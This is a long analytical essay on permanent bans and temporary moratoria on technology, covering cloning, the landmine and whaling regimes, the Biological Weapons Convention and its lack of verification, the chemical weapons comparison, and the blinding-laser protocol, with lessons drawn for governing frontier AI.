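# Permanent bans and temporary moratoria on technology: which held, why, and what carries over to frontier AI

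## What counts as a ban, a moratorium, and success

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous technologies in two main ways. They have banned some with no end date, as most states have done with biological weapons. They have paused others, usually to assess the danger or write rules, as molecular biologists did in the 1970s with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). The same choice now arises for the most capable AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a long pause that may need to last more than five years.

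In *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), the US President's Council on Bioethics proposed a permanent ban on one use of human cloning and a temporary moratorium on another. All seventeen members who recorded a view wanted Congress to permanently ban cloning to produce children. They feared that a moratorium would waste the best chance to get a lasting ban before anyone had cloned a child. They split on cloning embryos for medical research: seven would have banned it, seven would have allowed it under regulation, and three favoured a moratorium. The Council's lead proposal for this research was nevertheless a four-year moratorium. Opponents could take it as a step toward a ban, and supporters could use the time to gather evidence from animals and design safeguards.

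Neither half of the proposal became law. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, Congress enacted none of the cloning bills that followed the birth of Dolly the sheep.

### The terms

- A *permanent ban* is a prohibition with no end date, which stays in force unless someone acts to repeal it, amend it or leave it. The Biological Weapons Convention is one. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office, lists 189 member states and an article giving the treaty unlimited duration.
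- A *moratorium* is a stop that its makers mean to be temporary. It ends on a date, when some condition holds, or by a later decision. In 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists proposed one on pregnancies from gene-edited embryos, suggesting that five years might be about right, as Cohen reported in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (2019).
- A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, which is close to the definition in the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026). A draft cloning bill in the files of the Clinton White House's Domestic Policy Council had one: the prohibition would expire after five years, and a bioethics commission would report about six months earlier.
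- An *exit condition* is the finding or event that must occur before anyone may lift a restriction. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to hold off on engineering the climate until "transparent and effective" controls existed, an example from Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment*.
- A *default rule* determines what happens if nobody decides anything. Under the bioethics council's proposal, the moratorium on research cloning would have lapsed if Congress took no further action within four years.
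- *Verification* is the means by which parties check that others are complying, such as inspections, sensors and satellites. The Biological Weapons Convention has little of it: a state that suspects cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

### Where the forms blur

SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria* describes bans as permanent and moratoria as lasting until certain conditions are met. In practice, neither always fits that description.

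Permanent treaties usually have a withdrawal clause, which sets out how a state may leave and how much notice it must give. A member of the Biological Weapons Convention may leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Between June and August 2025, five countries bordering or near Russia gave six months' notice that they would leave the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which outlaws anti-personnel landmines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December, according to MAG, a mine-clearance charity, and Finland was due to follow in January. Poland's exit took effect on 20 February 2026 (Sandboxx, *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression*). *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster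 munitions convention in March 2025, a step that an item on ReliefWeb called unprecedented.

So a country at peace could leave the "permanent" ban with six months' notice. Ukraine could not, because it was at war and the treaty bars withdrawal during armed conflict. It announced a "suspension" instead, which the other members refused to recognise.

Temporary stops can become permanent in practice. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985/86 seasons. In its *Amendments to the Schedule*, the Commission promised a comprehensive assessment by 1990 at the latest but set no expiry date. Changing the limit takes a three-quarters vote, according to the California Coastal Commission's *Resolution; Opposition to International Whaling Commission proposal* (2010). Just Security describes the result as a de facto ban.

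Some moratoria are meant to be permanent. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US bioethics commission that was then considering cloning, Cook-Deegan observed that the word sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban". His example was the US refusal to fund certain research on embryos and fetuses, which he wrote was intended to be permanent. By the mid-1990s, the refusal took the form of a rider, a restriction that Congress attaches to a yearly spending law, so it expired each year unless Congress passed it again.

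Those who impose a moratorium sometimes deny that it exists. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve cases, including the European Union's halt on approving genetically modified crops. In 1999, twelve member states, enough to block any approval, announced that they would suspend authorisations until stricter rules were in place. The next approval under the new procedures came in April 2004. The EU's official position is that there was no moratorium, only normal, prudent assessment.

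A restriction's default rule is a better guide to how it will work in practice than its label, because the rule determines which side has to win a vote. Supporters of the Clinton-era cloning prohibition would have had to win a vote in Congress to keep it past its fifth year, while supporters of commercial whaling need a three-quarters majority of the commission to bring it back. By that measure, the whaling "pause" counts as a ban, whatever its drafters intended.

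How hard a restriction is to reverse also matters. In the 1990s both the United States and Germany blocked inheritable changes to human DNA. The US committee that reviewed gene therapy had written that it would "not at present entertain" such proposals, so it could reverse itself with an announcement. Germany had made the act a crime, so only its parliament could change course. Disagreement over how long a moratorium should last often reflects disagreement over whether the technology should ever be used. Just Security points out that those who want to stop a technology altogether will try to make a moratorium hard to undo, while those who only want time for research will ask for a short fixed term.

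### Four tests of success

*Compliance* is whether the actors a rule covers stopped doing what it forbids, so a narrow rule can have good compliance while actors outside it continue the activity. Cook-Deegan judged that the US funding ban on embryo research had held, with one possible infraction. But private clinics, which the ban did not cover, continued in vitro fertilisation research throughout, and the government lost its most direct means of influencing them.

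A single violation also does not mean that a restriction has failed. Cook-Deegan concluded that research moratoria work well in general but that isolated individuals may break them. Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, did so when he put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy without proper approval. He lost his chairmanship and several grants. A breach punished in this way is weak evidence against a rule, much weaker than a breach that colleagues copy.

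*Durability* is whether the rule stayed in force for as long as its makers intended. A permanent ban is meant to last indefinitely, and its durability is judged separately for each state. The Mine Ban Treaty has failed this test for five countries but still binds about 160. A moratorium is judged against its intended end point, not by the number of years it lasted. It has done its job if it ends on schedule with its question answered, but may not have if it is still running decades after its review date.

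*Effect* is whether someone would have built or used the technology without the rule. It is the hardest of the four to establish because it concerns a world that did not happen. The most useful evidence is usually how actors with the means and a motive behave, especially those the rule does not bind. Even that evidence can be inconclusive. The United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. By Abramson's account, it nonetheless made no new landmines, used them in only one isolated incident (Afghanistan, 2002) and transferred none of the prohibited kind until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty may have created a stigma that influenced even a country outside it, or the US military may have had little use for mines in those wars. The record up to 2024 fits both explanations. In December 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cleared the way for much wider use, so whatever had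 restrained the country was not strong enough to survive a change of policy.

*Purpose*, which applies only to moratoria, is whether people used the time to answer the question that prompted the stop. Herzog and Parson show that this depends on the kind of question, and they sort moratoria into three types accordingly. A risk-management moratorium gives people time to study a hazard and write controls. It succeeds if they finish the study and the controls are good enough to justify whatever comes next. A bargaining moratorium stops states from making provocative moves while they negotiate, and it succeeds if they reach an agreement or at least keep the peace. The freeze on territorial claims in Antarctica never resolved who owns what, but it has worked for decades because the claims came to matter less.

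The remaining type is a principled-conflict moratorium, where some opponents think the activity is wrong whatever its risks. Whether such a moratorium succeeds depends on who is judging. A halt to commercial whaling is a partial victory for people who think killing whales is wrong and a partial defeat for whalers, and better data on whale stocks will not resolve their disagreement. Herzog and Parson found that when the whaling commission's scientists repeatedly reported that some species could be hunted without risking extinction, opponents of whaling attacked the scientists' methods.

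A badly drafted moratorium can also defeat its own purpose. A moratorium has to cover the dangerous activity but leave room for the work that would reveal how dangerous it is. Some members of the bioethics council opposed the four-year moratorium on research cloning, arguing that only the research itself could show what it was worth and that no amount of animal work would substitute. With recombinant DNA, the scope was fairly easy to set because the main worry was that organisms would escape from the laboratory, and researchers could improve containment without running the risky experiments. A moratorium has no natural way to end when the only informative experiment is the dangerous one.

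### Technologies that nobody built, and bans that nobody minded

All of this assumes that we can find the cases. Matthijs Maas argued in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that the historical record is biased against restraint. People remember the weapons that states built and the arms-control efforts that collapsed. Weapons that were planned but never built are, at best, little known. Few people have heard that the physicist Edward Teller had plans for a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, or that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. States abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered.

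Maas adds that when a state drops a promising technology because of risk or moral objections, later observers tend to assume that the technology could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. They credit technical limits instead of restraint, which is another reason cases of restraint are undercounted.

The argument is persuasive only to the extent that its cases are real examples of restraint. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says that many need much more analysis. Some of those in the essay look doubtful as examples of deliberate restraint. He suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century partly because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine, but the batteries of the day seem at least as good an explanation. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament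 had outlawed them. Maas attributes restraint to real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public pressure in only "a few cases". He also warns that several features that helped in the past are weak or missing in AI.

Maas's hidden cases make restraint look more achievable, but they also make it harder for any particular treaty to pass the effect test. If states often abandon technologies when no rule requires it, then a technology staying unbuilt after a ban is weaker evidence that the ban was the cause.

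The better-documented cases are also a biased sample. Herzog and Parson, for instance, considered only moratoria that had taken effect and had attracted enough debate to produce a decent literature. Such a sample omits proposals that failed, like the American cloning bills, and the reasons they failed.

The opposite worry is that many celebrated bans concern things that few people wanted. This applies especially to pre-emptive bans, which lawmakers or diplomats adopt before the technology is widely built or used. Cook-Deegan recalled that in the 1980s there seemed "little to be lost" by forbidding inheritable genetic changes, since no one could make them safely or think of a pressing reason to try. He thought human cloning was in a similar position in 1997, and that the main use of a moratorium might be to stop an egocentric billionaire. Such a rule can rate highly on compliance and durability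 for years, yet provide almost no evidence about whether rules can hold back a technology that people badly want.

But demand for a banned technology can change. By 1995 researchers had proposed a way for women with defective mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy, which have genes of their own) to have healthy children, by moving the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg. The change would pass down the female line, and Cook-Deegan thought German law very likely made it a crime, though nobody had such a case in mind when they called for bans. Demand also changed, on a larger scale, under the landmine treaty. Its members near Russia kept to it while they felt safe, but five of them left within four years of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In both cases the long quiet period beforehand is weak evidence that the ban would hold, because a ban's record means little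 until someone it covers has a strong reason to want out.

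## Biological weapons: a permanent ban without inspections

The ban on biological weapons began as a response to poison gas, which killed more than 100,000 people in the First World War. On 17 June 1925, governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which outlawed the use of gas in war, along with "bacteriological methods of warfare". The protocol is still in force and had 146 members in April 2025 (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

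The Protocol belongs to the laws of war, so it restricts only what armies do to each other in a conflict. Members could still develop and store these weapons, and many reserved the right to retaliate in kind. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the result as a no-first-use agreement. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all worked on biological weapons in the following decades. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used them in China.

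### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The United States gave up its biological weapons before any treaty required it to. On 25 November 1969, after the first thorough presidential-level review, Richard Nixon renounced them altogether and limited American work to defence, such as immunisation. He cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). In February 1970 the White House extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms make.

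Nixon went less far on chemical weapons, promising only that the United States would not use them first. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), issued the same day, dropped the term "chemical and biological warfare" and required officials to refer to the two categories separately.

That separation made a treaty possible. In July 1969, Britain had proposed a convention on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted one treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, and warned that a separate biological treaty might intensify the chemical arms race. American diplomats replied that many states kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attack and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had done the same. Biological weapons had no comparable role and looked easier to deal with. The breakthrough came on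 30 March 1971, when the Soviet side accepted a treaty without chemical weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's history of the talks, printed with the treaty text. American and Soviet negotiators then wrote a draft together. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975.

### A definition that turns on purpose

Article I bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The same ban covers weapons, equipment and delivery systems made for spreading these agents or toxins in war or in any other hostile act.

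The ban has no list of prohibited organisms. Whether a laboratory complies depends on why it has a microbe and whether the amount fits that purpose. A vaccine manufacturer may keep a dangerous pathogen, but if it grows far more than vaccine work could need, the surplus has no peaceful justification and the state responsible is in breach.

This definition still works because the article applies to agents whatever their "origin or method of production", including agents that nobody had discovered or engineered in 1972. A list of banned agents would have needed constant amendment, and a state could have evaded it by designing an agent that was not on it.

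The drawback is that outsiders cannot see a purpose. The same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, as Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, points out, so an observer cannot immediately distinguish legitimate research from a covert programme. Defensive work is especially hard to judge, since scientists may study or even create a threat in order to protect against it. (Similar work, done for public health, prompted the later research pauses on dangerous pathogens.)

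Most of the other articles deal with what states must do about the prohibition:

- Members had nine months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes. The heads of US federal departments and agencies certified that theirs were in full compliance as of 26 December 1975.
- All members must cooperate with any investigation that the UN Security Council starts after a complaint, but each of the Council's five permanent members can veto one. Russia made the only formal complaint so far, in 2022, about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with it, and the Council declined to investigate.
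- Members had to hold a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, including in the light of new science. They have kept meeting at intervals of roughly five years.
- Although the treaty has no end date, a state may leave on three months' notice, half what the Mine Ban Treaty requires, if it explains its reasons. None has done so.
- An amendment binds only the states that accept it. A majority therefore cannot impose inspections on a member that does not want them.

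### Why nobody agreed to inspections

The ban has no inspections mainly because the Soviet Union refused them. It would support a treaty only without the verification provisions in earlier proposals, so the United States and Britain dropped them to get its signature. *Biological Weapons Arms Control*, a University of Maryland paper, notes that the Soviet Union would not consider on-site verification of any kind before the 1986 Stockholm conference, which dealt with military activity in Europe.

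The Western governments could also accept a treaty without inspections because they had little to lose. The United States had already renounced the weapons unilaterally, and Britain and Canada had announced that they had none. For them, such a treaty was better than none, because it might bind others to what they were already doing. The same governments insisted on verification for chemical weapons, which armies still valued, and waited another two decades to get it.

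France abstained when the UN General Assembly commended the convention by 110 votes to none, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate. France instead banned biological weapons under its own law. China called the treaty a "sham" because it left out chemical weapons. Both countries joined in 1984.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records, yet it broke the treaty on a larger scale than any other country is known to have done. In the early 1970s, as the treaty was being signed and ratified, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially developed vaccines and other civilian products. Much of its work was actually on weapons, adding to that of the laboratories the military already ran. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director until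 he left for the United States in 1992, estimated that it employed more than 30,000 people and that the whole programme employed about 60,000. These are one participant's estimates and include people doing civilian work, but no one disputes that the programme was very large.

Alibek also recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that assumption. Without inspections, officials who wanted the programme to continue could treat Nixon's renunciation as a trick.

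The clearest outward sign came in April 1979, when people in the Soviet industrial city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from a military microbiology facility in the city, and the United States raised the matter in March 1980, during the treaty's first review conference. The dispute lasted more than a decade because no international body had the right to inspect the site. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's advisers to abandon biological weapons, was among the Western scientists who thought the Soviet explanation plausible.

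Meselson eventually helped disprove it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he took a team to the city, where they interviewed survivors and the families of the dead and worked out where the victims had been in early April. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran from the military facility to the city's southern edge. Farther along the same line, livestock had died in villages up to about 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April. Bad meat would have caused illness wherever people bought and ate it, so the pattern pointed strongly to an airborne release from the facility.

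President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, had already admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme for twenty years. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that September to open sites to one another, but Russia never let visitors into its main military laboratories, and the arrangement petered out in the mid-1990s. In recent compliance reports, the US State Department still assesses that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

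No state punished the Soviet Union under the treaty. By the reasoning that applied to Martin Cline, whose colleagues and funders penalised him for breaking the rules on gene therapy, the unpunished Soviet breach was much more damaging. Tucker argues in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* that the treaty failed to prevent systematic violations because it lacked an enforcement mechanism. That probably explains why the breach lasted so long. It is less clear whether inspectors would have prevented it, since a government set on having the weapons might have refused to sign.

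### The inspection protocol and the working group

Members began trying to fill the gap in 1986, when they agreed to exchange data each year on relevant laboratories and activities. These confidence-building measures relied on each government to report honestly about itself. In 1991, with the Cold War ending, members asked experts to examine whether verification was technically possible, and in 1994 they set up a group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The group took much of its approach from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Dando and Whitby (*Journal on Chemical and Biological Weapons*, 2025) still think a stronger treaty will need similar tools: declarations of relevant sites, visits and inspections.

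The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001, and the negotiations stopped. The Bush administration argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American biodefence work and the commercial secrets of drug companies. Later administrations took much the same position. The United States told other members that it had re-examined the idea and concluded that a verification protocol would not effectively assure compliance. It said a legally binding system had to give "reasonable confidence" that other states were keeping their core commitments.

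This objection is serious, because finding nothing in a laboratory with a plausible civilian purpose proves little, and governments might relax as a result. But inspections can be useful without detecting every violation. In January 1991 the Soviet Union let British and American experts visit several Biopreparat institutes. The visits convinced them that the country had an offensive programme, because the scale and design of the institutes did not fit the civilian explanations. The experts had help from Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector who had run one of the institutes. Even so, the visits suggest that inspectors can recognise a very large programme, though a small one hidden in a working pharmaceutical plant would be far harder to find.

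Verification was off the agenda for most of the next two decades. In 2022 a review conference set up a working group to propose ways to strengthen the treaty, with compliance and verification as one of its seven topics. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from Geneva by Richard Guthrie, covers the group's penultimate session, in August 2026. On the first day, several delegations refused to confirm wording that delegates had already agreed in informal talks. The chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, sent everyone home early to "think about if they want to be serious".

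Talks improved later in the week, and by the end 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow. That figure exaggerates how close the group is to a deal. The group works by consensus, so a state can still reject the whole report after agreeing to every paragraph, and Iran and Russia have both raised objections in recent sessions. The chair had also set aside some of the hardest disputes, including the role of consensus in any new bodies and the use of economic sanctions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also describes a dispute over export controls, in which some states want easier access to biological technology and others want to keep the right to refuse exports.

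Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned on the last day that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie reports that individual delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better, and suggests the Geneva Protocol. The final session is set for 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* (2026), and a review conference is due to consider the results in 2027.

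On verification, the draft would create another working group, open to all members, to develop possible measures, so even full adoption would not produce inspectors. In August the United States was still raising questions about the words "legally binding". The best available outcome in 2026 is therefore a decision to resume, under a new mandate, roughly the discussion that stopped in 2001.

### Proposals to verify the treaty with AI

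The United States appeared to change its position on 23 September 2025. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, President Donald Trump said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant".

Little followed. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article on Zanders's blog The Trench, points out that Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the White House published no plan. American officials did hold a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), lists "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research,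 monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI. Russia had blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which lasted only one day, 15 December.

Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, agrees that AI will not solve verification by itself but thinks treaty supporters should use the opportunity anyway. An administration that distrusts international institutions might support this one if that meant exporting American technology. Fluegel suggests modest uses for AI, such as searching public information for signs of secret programmes. This could be useful because a handful of analysts cannot read everything the world's laboratories publish.

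But verification of this treaty has failed mainly for lack of access and agreement, and better analysis provides neither. Software cannot inspect a laboratory that a government keeps closed, and it cannot easily determine what a fermenter is for if the records are deliberately misleading. Members would also have to trust the system, including whoever built it and chose its data. When an NGO representative asked in Geneva how confidence in AI-assisted verification could be protected, the American speakers avoided the question.

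In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis (2026) doubts that governments could negotiate even a narrower deal limiting the use of AI to create biological weapons. Calls for such a deal grew in August 2026 after researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. Lewis sets three conditions for an agreement. The parties must see the same threat, agree that they need to act on it together, and be few in number. He thinks the first two are missing. China worries about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without slowing down, and Russia's thinking is unclear. China might also join talks chiefly to hold back the United States. Lewis writes that in past negotiations on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

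The convention's history supports part of this. Two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote the final draft between them, and the 189 members, who decide by consensus, have not agreed to add inspections since. It is less clear that a shared perception of the threat is enough. Both countries said in 1972 that biological weapons were repugnant, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme soon afterwards.

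Lewis also gives an example of how dual use makes remote monitoring difficult. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan on the basis of satellite images and a soil sample. Lewis describes the suspicion as one of biological weapons, but American officials had claimed to find a trace of a chemical used to make nerve gas. Judging a dual-use site from a distance is difficult in either case. Early negotiators on biological weapons had to consider whether to restrict breweries. Frontier AI may be easier to monitor, because its makers need large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors might be able to count.

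### The chemical weapons comparison

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, has nearly everything the biological treaty lacks. Like the biological treaty, it defines a weapon by purpose, but it also lists chemicals that states must declare. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague visit military sites and civilian chemical plants. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, though no member has ever done so.

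The inspectors have been very good at confirming that states destroyed what they declared. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its chemical stockpile, the last of about 72,000 tonnes that members had declared.

Inspectors have been much less good at finding chemical weapons that states hid. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its air force kept using chemical weapons. OPCW investigators found it responsible for several attacks, including one at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. Russia completed the verified destruction of its declared stockpile in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, one of a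 group of nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists. Another Novichok poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Western governments blamed the Russian state for both poisonings, and it denied responsibility.

The OPCW did make denial harder. Its laboratories confirmed the nerve agent in both Novichok cases, and its members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. The argument about Sverdlovsk lasted until the 1990s largely because the biological treaty has no comparable organisation to establish facts.

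Treaties bind only governments. The U.S. State Department has reported that the Islamic State group repeatedly used mustard agent in Iraq and Syria.

### Did the ban hold, and why?

The Biological Weapons Convention has lasted more than fifty years, and UNODA describes its membership as almost universal. Only eight states, including Israel, Egypt and Syria, remain outside it.

The Soviet programme alone makes the ban's compliance record poor. South Africa, a member since 1975, also violated the ban by running a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s. The number of other members that have cheated is unknown, and may remain so without inspections. The purpose test does not apply because it concerns moratoria, and this ban is permanent.

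The ban's effect is its most disputed aspect. Guthrie credits the treaty with a major role in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. The main alternative explanation is that few armies wanted them. Disease is slow, depends on conditions a commander cannot control, and may infect the attacker's own side. Lewis calls biological weapons "easy to create, but hard to use". On this view, the treaty banned weapons states with better options were content to do without, and nuclear powers had a much more reliable way to threaten mass death.

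The American decision fits this explanation only partly. Nixon did stress how uncontrollable the weapons were, but Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* describes the offensive programme he ended as having reached fruition after 25 years. Meselson had argued to the administration that by developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction, the United States was showing weaker countries how to threaten it. If that argument was persuasive, the problem was that the weapons might be too useful, at least to others. The Soviet Union, which also had nuclear weapons, went on to develop biological weapons for two decades with tens of thousands of workers.

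Others credit a taboo older than the treaty, the belief that deliberately spreading disease is abhorrent whoever does it. The taboo did not stop the Soviet programme, but Soviet behaviour is also evidence for this explanation. Rather than leave the treaty, which they could have done on three months' notice, Soviet leaders hid an entire industry and blamed an anthrax outbreak on tainted meat. They evidently thought that openly having biological weapons would do them great harm. No government today says it has biological weapons, whereas several of the nine countries with nuclear weapons boast of them.

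The record of chemical weapons helps separate the two explanations. The Geneva Protocol condemned both kinds of weapon in 1925, and the chemical ban has had much stronger verification since 1997. Chemical weapons still have the worse record on use, which is hard to explain if taboos and inspections mattered most. Iraq used them on a large scale against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria used them after joining the chemical treaty. This is probably because gas works quickly and mostly where the attacker releases it, which makes it more useful in battle than disease. The comparison is imperfect, since people may find disease more horrifying than poison. But it suggests that limited usefulness did most to prevent the use of biological weapons, while the taboo and the biological treaty did most to prevent open possession and the competition that might have come with it.

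Lewis concludes that AI does not change the incentives, because it makes weapons easier to design but not easier to control. This is plausible for governments but less reassuring about small groups, which may not care about retaliation or their own safety. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make biological weapons, then killed people on the Tokyo subway with nerve gas. Its members ignored the taboo and did not need a weapon that an army could use. They lacked the skill to make biological weapons, which AI may make easier to acquire.

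## Blinding laser weapons: a ban adopted before use

In October 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, which were only just reaching the market. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, dealt with weapons that several countries had already built. The laser ban is Protocol IV of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which states can attach protocols on particular weapons. According to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), the protocol was the first treaty since 1868, when governments outlawed exploding bullets, to prohibit a weapon before anyone used it in battle. Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and attended the negotiations.

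When the ban was adopted, no army was known to have put blinding lasers into service in significant numbers, but lasers had already caused some injuries in war. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) cites an American military intelligence report that lasers had very probably injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war, and at least two Americans suffered laser injuries in the 1991 Gulf War.

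### From science fiction to a negotiation

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Arkin (1995), *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The effort that succeeded began in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare it illegal to use lasers against people. A few states with an interest in the weapons objected. Doswald-Beck recalled that most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Sweden met the same indifference at the UN General Assembly that year and the next.

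The ICRC responded by holding four meetings between 1989 and 1991 to collect evidence from experts, including laser engineers, eye specialists, psychologists and military lawyers. One meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban had argued that blindness was no worse than other wounds and that a blinded soldier was better off than a dead one. At the last meeting, participants disagreed about whether existing law forbade deliberate blinding, but most wanted a new CCW protocol.

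In 1993 France requested a conference to review the CCW, mainly so that governments could tighten its rules on landmines. The review was also an opportunity to propose a ban on blinding lasers, but most governments did not want another weapon to distract from mines. The preparatory documents mentioned the possibility of new protocols only because Sweden kept pressing for it. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol and only the United States openly opposed one. Its delegate said the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit. Because the conference was likely to work by consensus, one determined opponent could have stopped the protocol.

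The ICRC took its case to ministries and the press with a short brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Associations of doctors, veterans and blind people joined the campaign.

### Two weapons and an American reversal

In early 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco displayed a laser called the ZM-87 at arms fairs in Manila and Abu Dhabi. In its sales leaflet, Norinco wrote that one of the laser's main uses was to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. The company claimed the laser could injure the naked eye at two to three kilometres, and the eyes of someone using a sevenfold magnifying sight at up to five kilometres. The laser weighed about 33 kilograms with its tripod.

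The American equivalent was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which fitted onto an M16 rifle. The US Army said it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres) and planned to buy roughly 2,500. Its official purpose was to find and disable enemy optics. Human Rights Watch pointed out that a laser does not damage binoculars. The lenses concentrate the beam on the user's retina, so "disabling" binoculars means blinding the person looking through them.

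In May 1995 Human Rights Watch (1995) published the first public list of ten American laser weapon programmes, including the LCMS. At the end of July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, asking him to prohibit deliberate blinding. The Pentagon argued about a prohibition all summer. On 31 August the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first fifty LCMS weapons and some training units. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness of "unenhanced vision", and that it would support negotiations on a ban.

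Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry's staff had chosen those words to protect the LCMS. But on 5 October, five weeks after Perry's statement, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the programme as negotiators in Vienna were finishing the text.

### What the protocol bans and what it allows

The conference set aside only four half-day sessions for lasers. A small group of states settled the hardest wording on 3 October and told the others that no other version was possible. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October. The protocol was the meeting's only success, because the landmine talks had deadlocked.

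Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The Americans read it as including weapons for which blinding was one function among several, and the ICRC persuaded delegates to write that meaning into the text.

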